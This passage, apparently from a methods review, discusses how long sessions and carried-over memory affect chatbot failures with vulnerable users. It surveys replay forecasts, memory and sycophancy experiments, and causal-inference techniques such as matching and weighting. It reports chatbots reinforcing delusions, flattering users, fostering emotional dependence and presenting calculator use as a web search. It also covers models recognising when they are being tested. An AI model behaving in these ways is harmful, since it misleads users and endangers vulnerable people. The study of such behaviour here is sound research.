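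This is informative stopping. To check its effect, the researchers continued the conversations that had ended early until they reached ten turns. The average score for concerning behavior rose by only 5.4%, or 0.23 points on a scale from 1 to 10. This suggests that the stopping rule had little effect on the scores, but it is weak evidence about long sessions. The original conversations already averaged almost eight turns, so the extension added only about two, and many of the continued conversations had ended because the chatbot had already failed.

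The rise in concerning behavior from turn to turn is also hard to attribute to length. The model playing the user had instructions to plan messages that would provoke a failure, so its eighth message was probably harder to answer safely than its first. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) assumes a similar escalation in its account of how AI psychosis develops, with users voicing their first delusional ideas at turns 4 to 6 and becoming more convinced and grandiose at turns 7 to 9. In a test scripted this way, a chatbot that handled mild delusions well and grandiose ones badly would seem to get worse as the conversation got longer, even if it ignored the history.

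In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) found that the type of user made a clear difference. They simulated 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. For comparison, they simulated people who posted about subjects such as engineering and cooking. A small language model imitated each person's style from five old posts and talked with one of three chatbots for 34 turns. A classifier then scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

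The scores rose by about 0.02 per turn for the first group and stayed flat or fell for the second. Since both groups had the same number of turns, length alone cannot explain the rise. The chatbot's replies also affected the scores. When the researchers told the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply, the first group's scores fell over the conversation.

These scores measure language, not chatbot misbehavior. The researchers trained the classifier on posts from the two kinds of communities, so it may partly detect the topic. A simulated user told to sound like someone who writes about paranoia may also keep returning to the subject, whatever the chatbot does. The researchers describe the conversations as stress tests, not faithful reproductions of how real users would behave.

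### Length or content

The evidence so far suggests that the content of the history matters more than its length. The most direct support comes from two experiments in which Weilnhammer and colleagues changed one message and kept the number of turns the same.

In each selected conversation, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behavior. They rewrote the user message just before it in a calmer tone and had the chatbot answer the new version. They also had it answer the original message again, so that the comparison would not depend on one unusually bad reply. The chatbot's answers to the calmer messages were much less concerning.

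In the second experiment, they rewrote the concerning reply itself and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the unchanged version, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading. Part of this effect may have come through the simulated user, who also saw the safer reply and could respond differently.

These experiments show that content can change a chatbot's behavior when the length of the history is fixed, but they don't rule out an additional effect of length. A direct test would place the same user message after 10 ordinary turns, 100 ordinary turns, 10 turns about a delusion and 100 turns about the delusion. If failures were more common after 100 ordinary turns than after 10, length would matter by itself. If only the delusional turns made a difference, the danger of a long session would come from its content.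 A company could then make even a very long session safer by removing or correcting earlier endorsements of the delusion, and limiting the length of ordinary sessions would be pointless.

### Replaying a company's own traffic

DelusionEval's histories come from people who were harmed, so its failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it broke each of 20 standards. After release, they measured the same rates in real use.

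For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 3.1 replies per 100,000 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and the rate later measured was 5.2. For replies that encouraged harmful emotional dependence, the forecast was 10.6 and the actual rate was 32.1. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

A forecast like this can fail because the conversations have changed since the earlier model, or because the replay differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

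forecast / actual rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / actual rate).

The first ratio compares the same model in the same test environment on different conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares replay with real use on the new model's own traffic, so it measures the error from the replay environment. These two effects can cancel. If replay gives 10 failures per 100,000 on old traffic and 20 on new traffic, and the actual rate is 10, the forecast matches the actual rate even though both ratios differ from 1 by a factor of two.

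The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they generated the test replies with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. Tools such as web search also complicate replay, because a repeated search may return different results from the original.

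This makes missing features a more serious explanation for GPT-4o's results in DelusionEval, although the calculator error involved a tool that has little to do with delusions. OpenAI could use the same method to resolve the question, by replaying GPT-4o on a random sample of its old conversations, with and without the original hidden instructions and memory, and comparing the results with the recorded replies.

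When a misbehavior rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same. The sample also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as conversations with file attachments.

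The published rates combine early and late turns, but a company could adapt the method to study long sessions. It could sample user messages sent after turn 50, have the model answer each one with the full history and again with only the last ten turns, and compare the failure rates. Unlike DelusionEval, this would show how much history matters in a representative set of long sessions. It would not show what would happen if people who now stop at turn 10 continued to turn 50.

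Ordinary conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of conversations from several standard evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. DelusionEval may be easier to recognize because Moore and colleagues protected users' privacy by replacing names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

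Outside researchers have fewer options. Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave weaker but still useful forecasts. Replaying public logs also can't reproduce the features of the live service. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test chatbots through the apps and websites people use, and compares results from these interfaces with results from developer APIs.

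### Words the model did not write

In most replay studies, the history contains another model's replies, and the tested model receives them as if they were its own. GPT-5.2 apologized to Lee for not redirecting him more firmly sooner, although GPT-5 had written the earlier replies. A model may behave strangely after a hundred turns in which it appears to have called itself Anima, if it would never have called itself that otherwise.

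The deployment forecasts give some idea of how much this matters. The conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed differed in both the users' messages and the earlier model's replies, and together these differences changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But the models were successive releases from one company, and the conversations were mostly ordinary. GPT-4o's replies in the middle of a delusional spiral probably differ more from what GPT-5.4 would write.

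The tested model might also never reach such a history in its own conversations. Suppose that after a long shared delusion, model A fails in 40% of replies and model B in 20%. Replay would rank A as more dangerous. But if A challenges delusions early, only 1% of its conversations with vulnerable users may reach that point, compared with 10% of B's. A would then fail at that point in 0.4% of its conversations with vulnerable users and B in 2%, five times as often. Replay measures how a model behaves once a conversation has gone wrong, but the risk to users also depends on how often that happens.

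The recorded user also can't react to the new reply. If the tested model's reply at turn 30 urges Lee to call his sister, a real person might call her, argue, or close the window. In the transcript, his next message is still the one he sent after the original chatbot agreed with him. Replay therefore can't show whether a safer reply would have shortened the session or made the next message easier to answer.

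## Memory that carries over between sessions

Replay varies how much of one conversation the model receives, but many chatbots also receive text from earlier conversations. The model can therefore receive a long history even on the first turn of a new session.

### How memory enters a prompt

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. A chatbot "remembers" a user because software stores information from earlier sessions and adds some of it to the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. The added text may be a list of saved facts, a summary of many conversations, or passages from old transcripts that a search matched to the new message.

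According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory saved facts mostly in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and a 2026 version combines many conversations into a summary that changes over time. A breakdown that a user mentions in passing may therefore influence replies weeks later. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected email accounts as possible sources, and warns that the summary shown to users may leave out details the chatbot can use. Someone who reads only the visible conversation can't tell what else was in the prompt.

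Session length therefore understates how much earlier conversation the chatbot is exposed to. If someone discusses a theory for 300 turns on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday, the log restarts at turn 1, but the prompt may already describe the theory. Suppose the per-turn risk is 0.1% without such a history and 0.5% with it. If every late turn has this history, and half of the early turns have it through memory, the late rate is 0.5% and the early rate is 0.3%. Late turns then look 1.7 times as risky as early ones, although the history multiplies the risk by five. Memory can also carry the effects of one week into the next, which complicates comparisons of the same person over time.

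### Why accounts with memory might look worse

Users who rely on a chatbot have more reason to keep memory on. OpenAI lets people turn memory off, and it offered the 2026 version to paying US customers first. Suppose 20% of users with memory and 5% of users without it are vulnerable, and that the chatbot fails in 1% of replies to vulnerable users and 0.1% of replies to others. The failure rate is then 0.28% with memory and 0.145% without it, almost twice as high, even if memory has no effect on any reply.

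Memory also contains more records of distress for users who have been distressed. A remembered suicide attempt can make an otherwise acceptable answer a serious failure, as can a disclosure earlier in the same session. A rater who can see the memory will therefore count more failures for these users, even if other users receive identical replies. But the same information could help the model answer more carefully.

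Text added from memory may change the reply even when the user has never been in distress. A list of the user's opinions and talents, together with an instruction to personalize, might make a model more agreeable about everything.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the excess misbehavior comes entirely from who uses memory, turning memory off would not help. If the model ignores a remembered crisis, turning memory off would hide the crisis from the model without making the user any safer. If the remembered text itself makes the model too agreeable, a developer could change what the software stores or how the prompt presents it.

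Another problem with comparing accounts by their memory settings is that an account with memory off may still draw on past conversations. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may still use some context for safety purposes when the risk is high, and high-risk conversations matter most here.

### The same question with and without memory

Experiments can rule out user selection by asking a model the same question with and without a user's history. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real histories from 38 US students, who used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten accounts of everyday disputes, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the accounts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.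 A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or imply that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile of at most 20 sentences that a language model wrote from that history. The changes in this table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
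|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, a few sentences of memory had a much larger effect than the two weeks of conversation they came from. The number of earlier turns is therefore a poor predictor of memory's effect.

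The researchers also tested irrelevant context by joining unrelated conversations, generated by ChatGPT and containing nothing about the student, until they were as long as the real history. This raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini (compared with 4 for the real history), 9 in Gemini (compared with 12) and 15 in Llama (compared with 25). Much of the effect of a long history in these models may therefore have nothing to do with the user. The Llama figures are less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude 55% of the irrelevant contexts and 38% of the real ones after the model produced gibberish.

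The effect of the memory profiles is harder to interpret because the prompt containing the profile also told the model to use the student's personality traits in its reply, while the full history came without such an instruction. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information. They could have tested this by giving the model the same instruction with another student's profile, since an equal effect would mean the student's own history was irrelevant.

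The published changes also strictly apply only to the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for how the effect differs in each of those groups. Those differences were not statistically significant, and the average effect across all participants is probably similar, but 38 people are too few to rule out sizable differences.

Later studies support the idea that memory can change replies, though most used memories designed to cause trouble. *PersistBench* (2026) combined neutral questions with memories of plainly false or extreme opinions, and found that models mirrored those opinions without any pressure from the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies with memory were worded more deferentially and agreeably for every user profile it tested. Its prompt for those replies also included an instruction to act as the user's friend and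 be engaging, so again the effect of the memory is hard to separate from that of the instruction.

The form in which a chatbot receives its memories can also affect sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with five model families on invented conversations in which users expressed misconceptions about science, medicine or morality. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher when the model received extracted memories than when it received the conversation itself. The researchers mainly blame the extraction, which kept snippets of what the user had said but dropped the context that corrected them. In the same way, a chatbot that had challenged a user's delusion could start the next session with a note that the user has made a great discovery and no record of the challenge.

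Memory does not always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalized replies were more emotionally validating in every setting. Personalization made the model's judgment more independent when it gave personal advice and less independent in debates, but did not change it in disputes about who was in the wrong. The last result seems at odds with Jain and colleagues' findings on disputes from the same forum, but the two studies measured agreement differently.

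These experiments mostly concern flattery and mistaken opinions. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to vulnerable users. The researchers turned 22 people's donated chat histories into 1,584 simulated users by varying tone and health knowledge, then ran each one through 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. After the thirtieth session, they inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Afterward, the assistant's advice fit the user's readiness less well than in matched sessions without a crisis, largely because it recommended steps too early.

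This shows that an assistant with memory can handle the aftermath of a crisis badly, but not that memory is the reason, because the assistant had memory in every condition and only the crisis varied. An assistant without memory might have done better or worse after the same crisis. The 14,256 simulations also all derive from 22 people, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated simulations would.

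### The chat product and the bare model

Most of these experiments used the API, which lets software send requests directly to a model. Companies don't offer their chat products' memory through the API, so Jain and colleagues had to build their own. DelusionEval likewise replayed conversations without the memories the original chatbot may have had. The evidence doesn't support treating every difference between a product and its API as an effect of memory.

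*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers ran 14 scenarios with each of two models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat product and the API. Two research assistants scored each reply for bad behaviors, such as reinforcing delusions, and good ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

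ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the chat product, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat product did worse. Between August and October 2025, ChatGPT-5's results through the API also went from about ten times as much bad behavior as good to roughly the reverse.

The researchers in this study used new accounts and temporary chats, so the product had no past conversations with the simulated user to draw on. They list the influence of memory as something they could not test. The differences must have other causes, possibly hidden instructions, safety filters, or a system that passes sensitive messages to another model.

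A larger comparison points the same way. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both APIs and chatbot interfaces, with memory switched off. Accuracy was still 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs. Adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions did not reliably close the gap.

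Real accounts give more varied answers than the API does. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but only 35% of answers from people's accounts. Personal history probably contributed to this gap, but other differences between the product and the API may have too, and the study did not assign memory to users.

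ChatGPT's temporary chats allow a cleaner test. Before starting one, a user can choose whether it draws on existing memories, and the chat creates no new ones. Researchers could ask volunteers to send the same message many times in both kinds of temporary chat, in random order. Each person would be compared only with themselves, so user selection couldn't explain a difference. The unpersonalized option also removes custom instructions and plugins, so volunteers would have to clear those first. Some uses of context for safety remain active, which could still make the two kinds of chat more alike in a crisis.

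### Assigning memory at random

A test of single replies can't show whether memory leads people to confide more, return more often or stay longer. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people willing to use a chatbot with or without memory, randomly assign the setting, and compare misbehavior over the following weeks. The result would apply only to people who accept either setting. To test realistic histories, researchers could recruit people whose chatbots already have months of stored memories and turn memory off for half of them. A third group could keep all memories except those about distress, to separate the effect of remembered crises from the effect of the other text that memory adds.

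Published trials have randomly varied whether a chatbot remembers earlier sessions, but they have not measured how often it misbehaves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 UK adults who talked with versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on weekdays for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to a model with or without access to their earlier chats. Access made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model.

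*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analyzed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions in one group, a profile based on a survey in another, and neither in a control group. Memory did not significantly affect how close people felt to the chatbot or how appropriate they found its replies. These ratings are a weak test of safety because people may approve of a reply that confirms a false belief. After a pilot in which the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, the researchers instructed it not to do so in any group. This instruction may have removed some of the misbehavior that memory could amplify.

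In the first session, before any memories existed, people in the memory group unexpectedly reported being less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. The only planned difference was that their chatbot's prompt already contained instructions on how to personalize, which the researchers mention as a possible cause. If they are right, the instruction that came with the profiles could also explain much of Jain and colleagues' results.

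Memory may also change what people disclose. Akbulut and colleagues counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures with memory and 3.04 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. If memory leads people to mention a crisis more often, the chatbot has more chances to fail, and failures per session could rise even if it handles each disclosure equally well. Comparing only the replies to disclosures would not fully solve this, because the people who disclose might differ between the memory and no-memory groups. Researchers could add the same set of test messages for every participant.

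A trial that counted serious failures would need to be far larger. Williams and colleagues measured about 5 replies per 100,000 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in GPT-5.4's real traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need roughly 460,000 replies in each group, and more if the failures are concentrated among a few users. Akbulut and colleagues' trial had 4,960 conversations, and would have produced two or three such failures if each conversation had ten replies (an illustrative figure). OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and could run a large enough trial on a small fraction of them.

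## Comparing similar users by stratification, matching and weighting

Without randomization, an analyst can still compare long and short sessions among users who were similar before the sessions began. How well this works depends mostly on what the analyst knows about the users.

### A twelvefold difference that is really twofold

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 users each exchange 1,000 turns with a chatbot in a month, some in many short sessions and others in a few long ones. Records from before that month show that 100 of the users are vulnerable.

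| Users | Sessions | Number of users | Failures per 1,000 turns | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Short | 810 | 0.1 | 81 |
| Other | Long | 90 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Vulnerable | Short | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Vulnerable | Long | 60 | 10 | 600 |

Long sessions contain 618 failures in 150,000 turns, or 4.12 per thousand. Short sessions contain 281 in 850,000, or 0.33 per thousand. The crude ratio is about 12.5, although long sessions only double the rate among vulnerable users and among other users. The rest of the gap arises because 40% of users in long sessions are vulnerable, compared with about 5% in short ones.

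Standardization gives both session lengths the same mix of users. The analyst multiplies the rate in each group by that group's share of all users, then adds the results:

- long sessions: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18 failures per 1,000 turns
- short sessions: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 failures per 1,000 turns

The standardized ratio is 2, which is the causal effect of session length only if users in long and short sessions are otherwise alike within each group.

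Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer. It weights each user by one divided by the probability that a user of their kind has their session length. Only 10% of the other users have long sessions, so each of the 90 who do counts as ten people. The remaining weights are 1/0.9 for other users with short sessions, 1/0.6 for vulnerable users with long ones and 1/0.4 for vulnerable users with short ones.

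*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) calls the weighted sample a pseudopopulation. Here it contains 100 vulnerable users and 900 others in each session-length group, so vulnerability is no longer associated with session length. The weighted failures are 18 / 0.1 + 600 / 0.6 = 1,180 in long sessions and 81 / 0.9 + 200 / 0.4 = 590 in short ones. Each total covers a million weighted turns, so the rates are again 1.18 and 0.59 per thousand turns.

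### Why adjustment does not excuse the model

The ratio of 2 measures the effect of session length, not how well the model treats vulnerable people, who encounter failures 50 times as often as other users in both short and long sessions. That difference is also a model tendency, because it depends on how this model answers the messages vulnerable users send. Those messages may be harder to answer safely, but DelusionEval found large differences between models answering the same people.

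The difference also matters for deciding what to fix. If the doubling is causal, moving every user to short sessions without changing the number of turns would reduce failures from 899 to 590 (34%). Answering vulnerable users as safely as everyone else, with session lengths unchanged, would reduce them to 115 (87%).

Vulnerability can also modify the effect of session length, and a single standardized figure then depends on which group of users the analyst standardizes to. Suppose that long sessions double the failure rate for vulnerable users but make no difference for others, who have 0.1 failures per 1,000 turns at either length. Long sessions then add 0.5 failures per 1,000 turns when the analyst standardizes to all users, but 2.0 when the analyst standardizes to current users of long sessions, 40% of whom are vulnerable. A company considering a limit on session length needs the second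 figure, because the limit would shorten those users' sessions.

### Propensity scores and matching

With one trait and two groups, a table is enough. Real users differ in age, psychiatric history, topic, time of day and much else, and a table that crossed all of these would be mostly empty. Analysts therefore often combine the traits into a propensity score, the probability that someone with those traits has the exposure. They usually estimate it with logistic regression. In the example, the score for having long sessions is 0.6 for vulnerable users and 0.1 for others. Robins and colleagues cite Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 result that, without unmeasured confounding, an analyst can treat the score as if it were the only confounder.

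Matching then pairs each user in long sessions with a user in short sessions who has a similar score. In the example, all 90 other users in long sessions are matched, but only 40 vulnerable users have short sessions, so 20 of the 60 vulnerable users in long sessions remain unmatched. The matched users have 418 failures in long sessions and 209 in short ones, again a ratio of 2. The rates, 3.2 and 1.6 failures per thousand turns, apply to the matched group, which has a far larger share of vulnerable people than the user base does.

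The analyst should match only on information that precedes the exposure. For session length, this means records from before the session and perhaps its first few turns. An analyst could take all sessions that reach turn 10 and match them on topic, time of day and any distress expressed so far. But those turns include ten chatbot replies, which may already have affected the user. Matching on only the opening message avoids this problem, but that message often reveals little about how the session will go.

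*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compared customer support chats at Alibaba handled by AI under human supervision with chats handled entirely by people. The researchers matched the chats on the customer's initial frustration and urgency, the type of problem and the worker's past performance. They found matches for 11,069 of the 11,507 AI chats.

But they matched AI chats that a human later had to take over separately from those that needed no help. A chat that a human had to take over had probably turned out harder than its opening suggested, while the human-handled chat it was matched with only had to start the same way. The same problem would arise if someone picked out the long sessions that ended in a crisis and then matched them with short ones.

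Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied matching to users of the companion app Replika. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and dated each person's exposure from their first post in a Replika community. For comparison, they selected users who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, users who posted about voice assistants, and users who posted about neither. People in the last group had no exposure date, so the researchers assigned each a placebo date drawn from the same distribution as the real ones.

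Researchers matched Replika users with comparison groups on activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of mental illness, then compared how each group's language changed from the year before a reference date to the year after. Replika users came to express more grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups, and focused more on other people.

The placebo dates prevent a general change on Reddit from looking like an effect of Replika. However, a year of earlier posts is an imprecise measure of someone's state on the day they install the app. The matching may pair someone whose marriage ended last week with someone who had an equally cheerful year but no such loss. The starting date is also the first post about Replika, not the first use, so some of the earlier posts may already reflect the app's influence. People who tried Replika briefly and gave it up are unlikely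 to have written "my Replika", which leaves a group that had become attached. The study also measures changes in users, not the quality of Replika's replies.

Shimgekar and colleagues used matching to study effect modification by vulnerability, with every conversation in the main comparison set at 34 turns. Before simulating the Reddit users, they divided them into seven strata by propensity score, based on 74 measures of word use, a numerical summary of what each person wrote about, and the number of posts. They dropped one stratum because it had too few comparison users. In the other six, the average difference between the groups on these measures fell from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations. Delusion-related language rose only in the vulnerable group, and the result also held for conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

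This is fairly good evidence that turns affect different simulated users differently. It would be stronger if the matching variables were less closely related to the trait under study. People who post about hearing voices and people who post about cooking almost by definition write about different things, so they are hard to match closely on content. An average difference of 0.10 can also include large differences on a few measures.

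### Why final length is a misleading category

An analyst who classifies sessions by final length uses information that isn't available until the session ends. This can create immortal time, which *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines as a span of follow-up in which, because of how the researchers defined the exposure, the outcome could not have occurred.

Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain the problem by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists have to live long enough after their discovery to receive the prize, and those who die before then count as non-winners. Winners will therefore seem to live longer even if the prize has no effect on their health.

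Suppose a chatbot company's software closes a session as soon as it detects a serious failure, and each turn has a 1% risk of such a failure. Without a failure, half of users would stop at turn 20 and half at turn 100. An analyst classifies sessions of more than 50 turns as long and the rest as short. No long session can contain a failure in its first 50 turns, because the failure would have ended it. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.1% per turn in short sessions and 0.44% in long ones, so long sessions look almost five times as safe even though the risk per turn is the same. If failures instead keep users talking, the bias is reversed.

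Leaving out the first 50 turns of each long session corrects the rate in long sessions to 1%, but the rate in short sessions stays too high at 2.1%, because they still include all the sessions that would have been long if the chatbot hadn't failed. Yang and colleagues explain more generally that the bias comes from who enters each group, and that removing the immortal time doesn't change this.

Such errors are common and can reverse a conclusion. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 studies of drug treatments, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting points. In one dataset on chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, an analysis with immortal time suggested that the treatment cut the hazard of death by 44% (a hazard ratio of 0.56). An analysis designed like a trial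 gave a hazard ratio of 1.12, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

Assigning each turn to an exposure band by its position in the session, as described earlier, avoids the immortal time. The analyst may instead want to compare two courses of action, such as stopping by turn 20 and continuing to turn 100, and look at an outcome like the user's state a week later. At turn 1, every session is compatible with both. Hansford and colleagues recommend a method called clone-censor-weight for this situation:

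1. Copy every session and assign one copy to each course of action.
2. Drop a copy when the session departs from its assignment. The "stop by turn 20" copy goes if the user is still talking at turn 21, and the "continue to turn 100" copy goes if the user leaves early.
3. Weight the remaining copies so that they also represent similar users whose copies were dropped.

The last step needs good information about why people stop, which is where chat logs are weakest.

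Studies that start with people who are already heavy users face a related bias. People who had a bad experience may have quit, leaving those who tolerated it. Hansford and colleagues describe how this misled research on hormone therapy. A study of women who were already taking it found less heart disease, while a later randomized trial found more. Other researchers reanalyzed the first study's data, comparing women who had just started therapy with women who had not, and also found an increased risk. Chatbot studies would similarly do better to follow people from their first weeks on a service.

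### Distress that earlier replies have changed

Matching users at the start of a session does not account for distress that develops during it. In the earlier example of 2,000 users who feared that someone was watching them, adjusting for distress hid the effect of the chatbot's first endorsement, but ignoring distress made the second endorsement appear to have an effect when it had none.

Robins and colleagues developed marginal structural models for this problem. Their main example was the HIV drug zidovudine (AZT). Doctors tended to start it when a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell. The count predicted survival, and the drug also changed the count. They used this changing confounder to calculate weights and left it out of the final comparison.

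Let *A*₀ and *A*₁ record whether the chatbot endorsed the fear at turns 10 and 20, and let *L*₀ and *L*₁ be the user's distress just before each reply. With two periods, as Sium (2026), in *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings*, writes it out, each user's weight is

[P(*A*₀) / P(*A*₀ | *L*₀)] × [P(*A*₁ | *A*₀) / P(*A*₁ | *A*₀, *L*₀, *L*₁)].

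Each denominator is the probability of the reply this user received, given their distress and any earlier reply. The numerators, which leave out distress, keep the weights from becoming more extreme than necessary. A longer session adds one fraction for each further period.

In the example, the first reply depended only on chance, so the first fraction is 1. At turn 20, the chatbot endorsed the fear for 70% of distressed users and 20% of calm users. Among all users whose fear it had already endorsed once, the rate was 50%. A distressed user with two endorsements therefore has a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and a calm user with two endorsements has a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

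| Endorsements | Distressed at turn 20 | Users | Weight | Weighted users | Share reaching turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | 420 | 0.71 | 300 | 50% |
| Two | No | 80 | 2.50 | 200 | 10% |
| None | Yes | 60 | 2.33 | 140 | 50% |
| None | No | 640 | 0.875 | 560 | 10% |

Without weights, 43.6% of the users with two endorsements reach turn 100, compared with 13.4% of those with none, a gap of 30 percentage points. With weights, the shares are 34% and 18%. This 16-point gap is the true effect, due entirely to the first reply. The "model" in the method's name is a regression of the outcome on the sequence of replies, fitted to the weighted users.

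The same approach can correct for users who leave. Robins and colleagues treat dropping out as one more exposure and weight the people who remain by the inverse of their probability of remaining. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical users, the average risk appeared to rise from 5.6% to 14.6% over 20 turns because users whose story the chatbot had questioned left sooner. Each remaining session in that group gets a weight of 1 / 0.85²⁰, or about 26, and each remaining session in the other group gets 1 / 0.95²⁰, or about 2.8. The weighted average after 20 turns is 5.6%, the same as at the start.

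All of this depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounding in any period, so the records must include everything that influences both the exposure and the outcome. The second is adequate overlap, which means that every kind of user has some chance of each exposure. Robins and colleagues note that data cannot confirm the first assumption. Their models can estimate whether an exposure's effect differs by traits measured at the start, but not whether it differs for people who have become distressed since then.

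The probabilities needed for weighting are easier to estimate for a chatbot's replies than for a doctor's decisions. To estimate how likely its model was to endorse a delusion at turn 20, a company could restore the exact prompt, generate a hundred replies and count the endorsements. This would give the denominator of the weight almost directly, without guessing what influenced the model. The same method doesn't work for session length, because the user decides when to stop.

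### An audit of companion chatbots

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, stratified by what the user had just written. Their audit covers about 47,000 turns with three chatbots. Users donated 98 conversations with Character.AI and 47 with Replika. The other 386 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked with GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, with memory carried over between sessions.

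A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress about an outside event, internal distress or the expression of a significant belief. It sorted each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The researchers then estimated the probability of each kind of reply given the kind of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the scores that would best explain a system's replies. On conversations set aside for testing, this method predicted replies about as well overall as simple conditional frequencies did.

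When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. The comparison is between messages of the same type, so these gaps don't arise merely because one service receives more distressed messages. But they may still reflect differences between people who donate their logs and people who join a study, and the researchers describe them as differences between datasets, not between the chatbots alone.

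The change over time in GPT-4.1's replies is more relevant to prolonged use. The probability that the model asked a follow-up question after a message about internal distress fell by about 8 percentage points per week. The share of replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by almost 4 percentage points per week, but pushback on what the user had said accounted for only 8% of that rise.

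The researchers used standardization, across weeks rather than session lengths, to check whether the users had changed instead of the replies. They held the mix of message types at its first-week values and recalculated, and the decline in follow-up questions remained.

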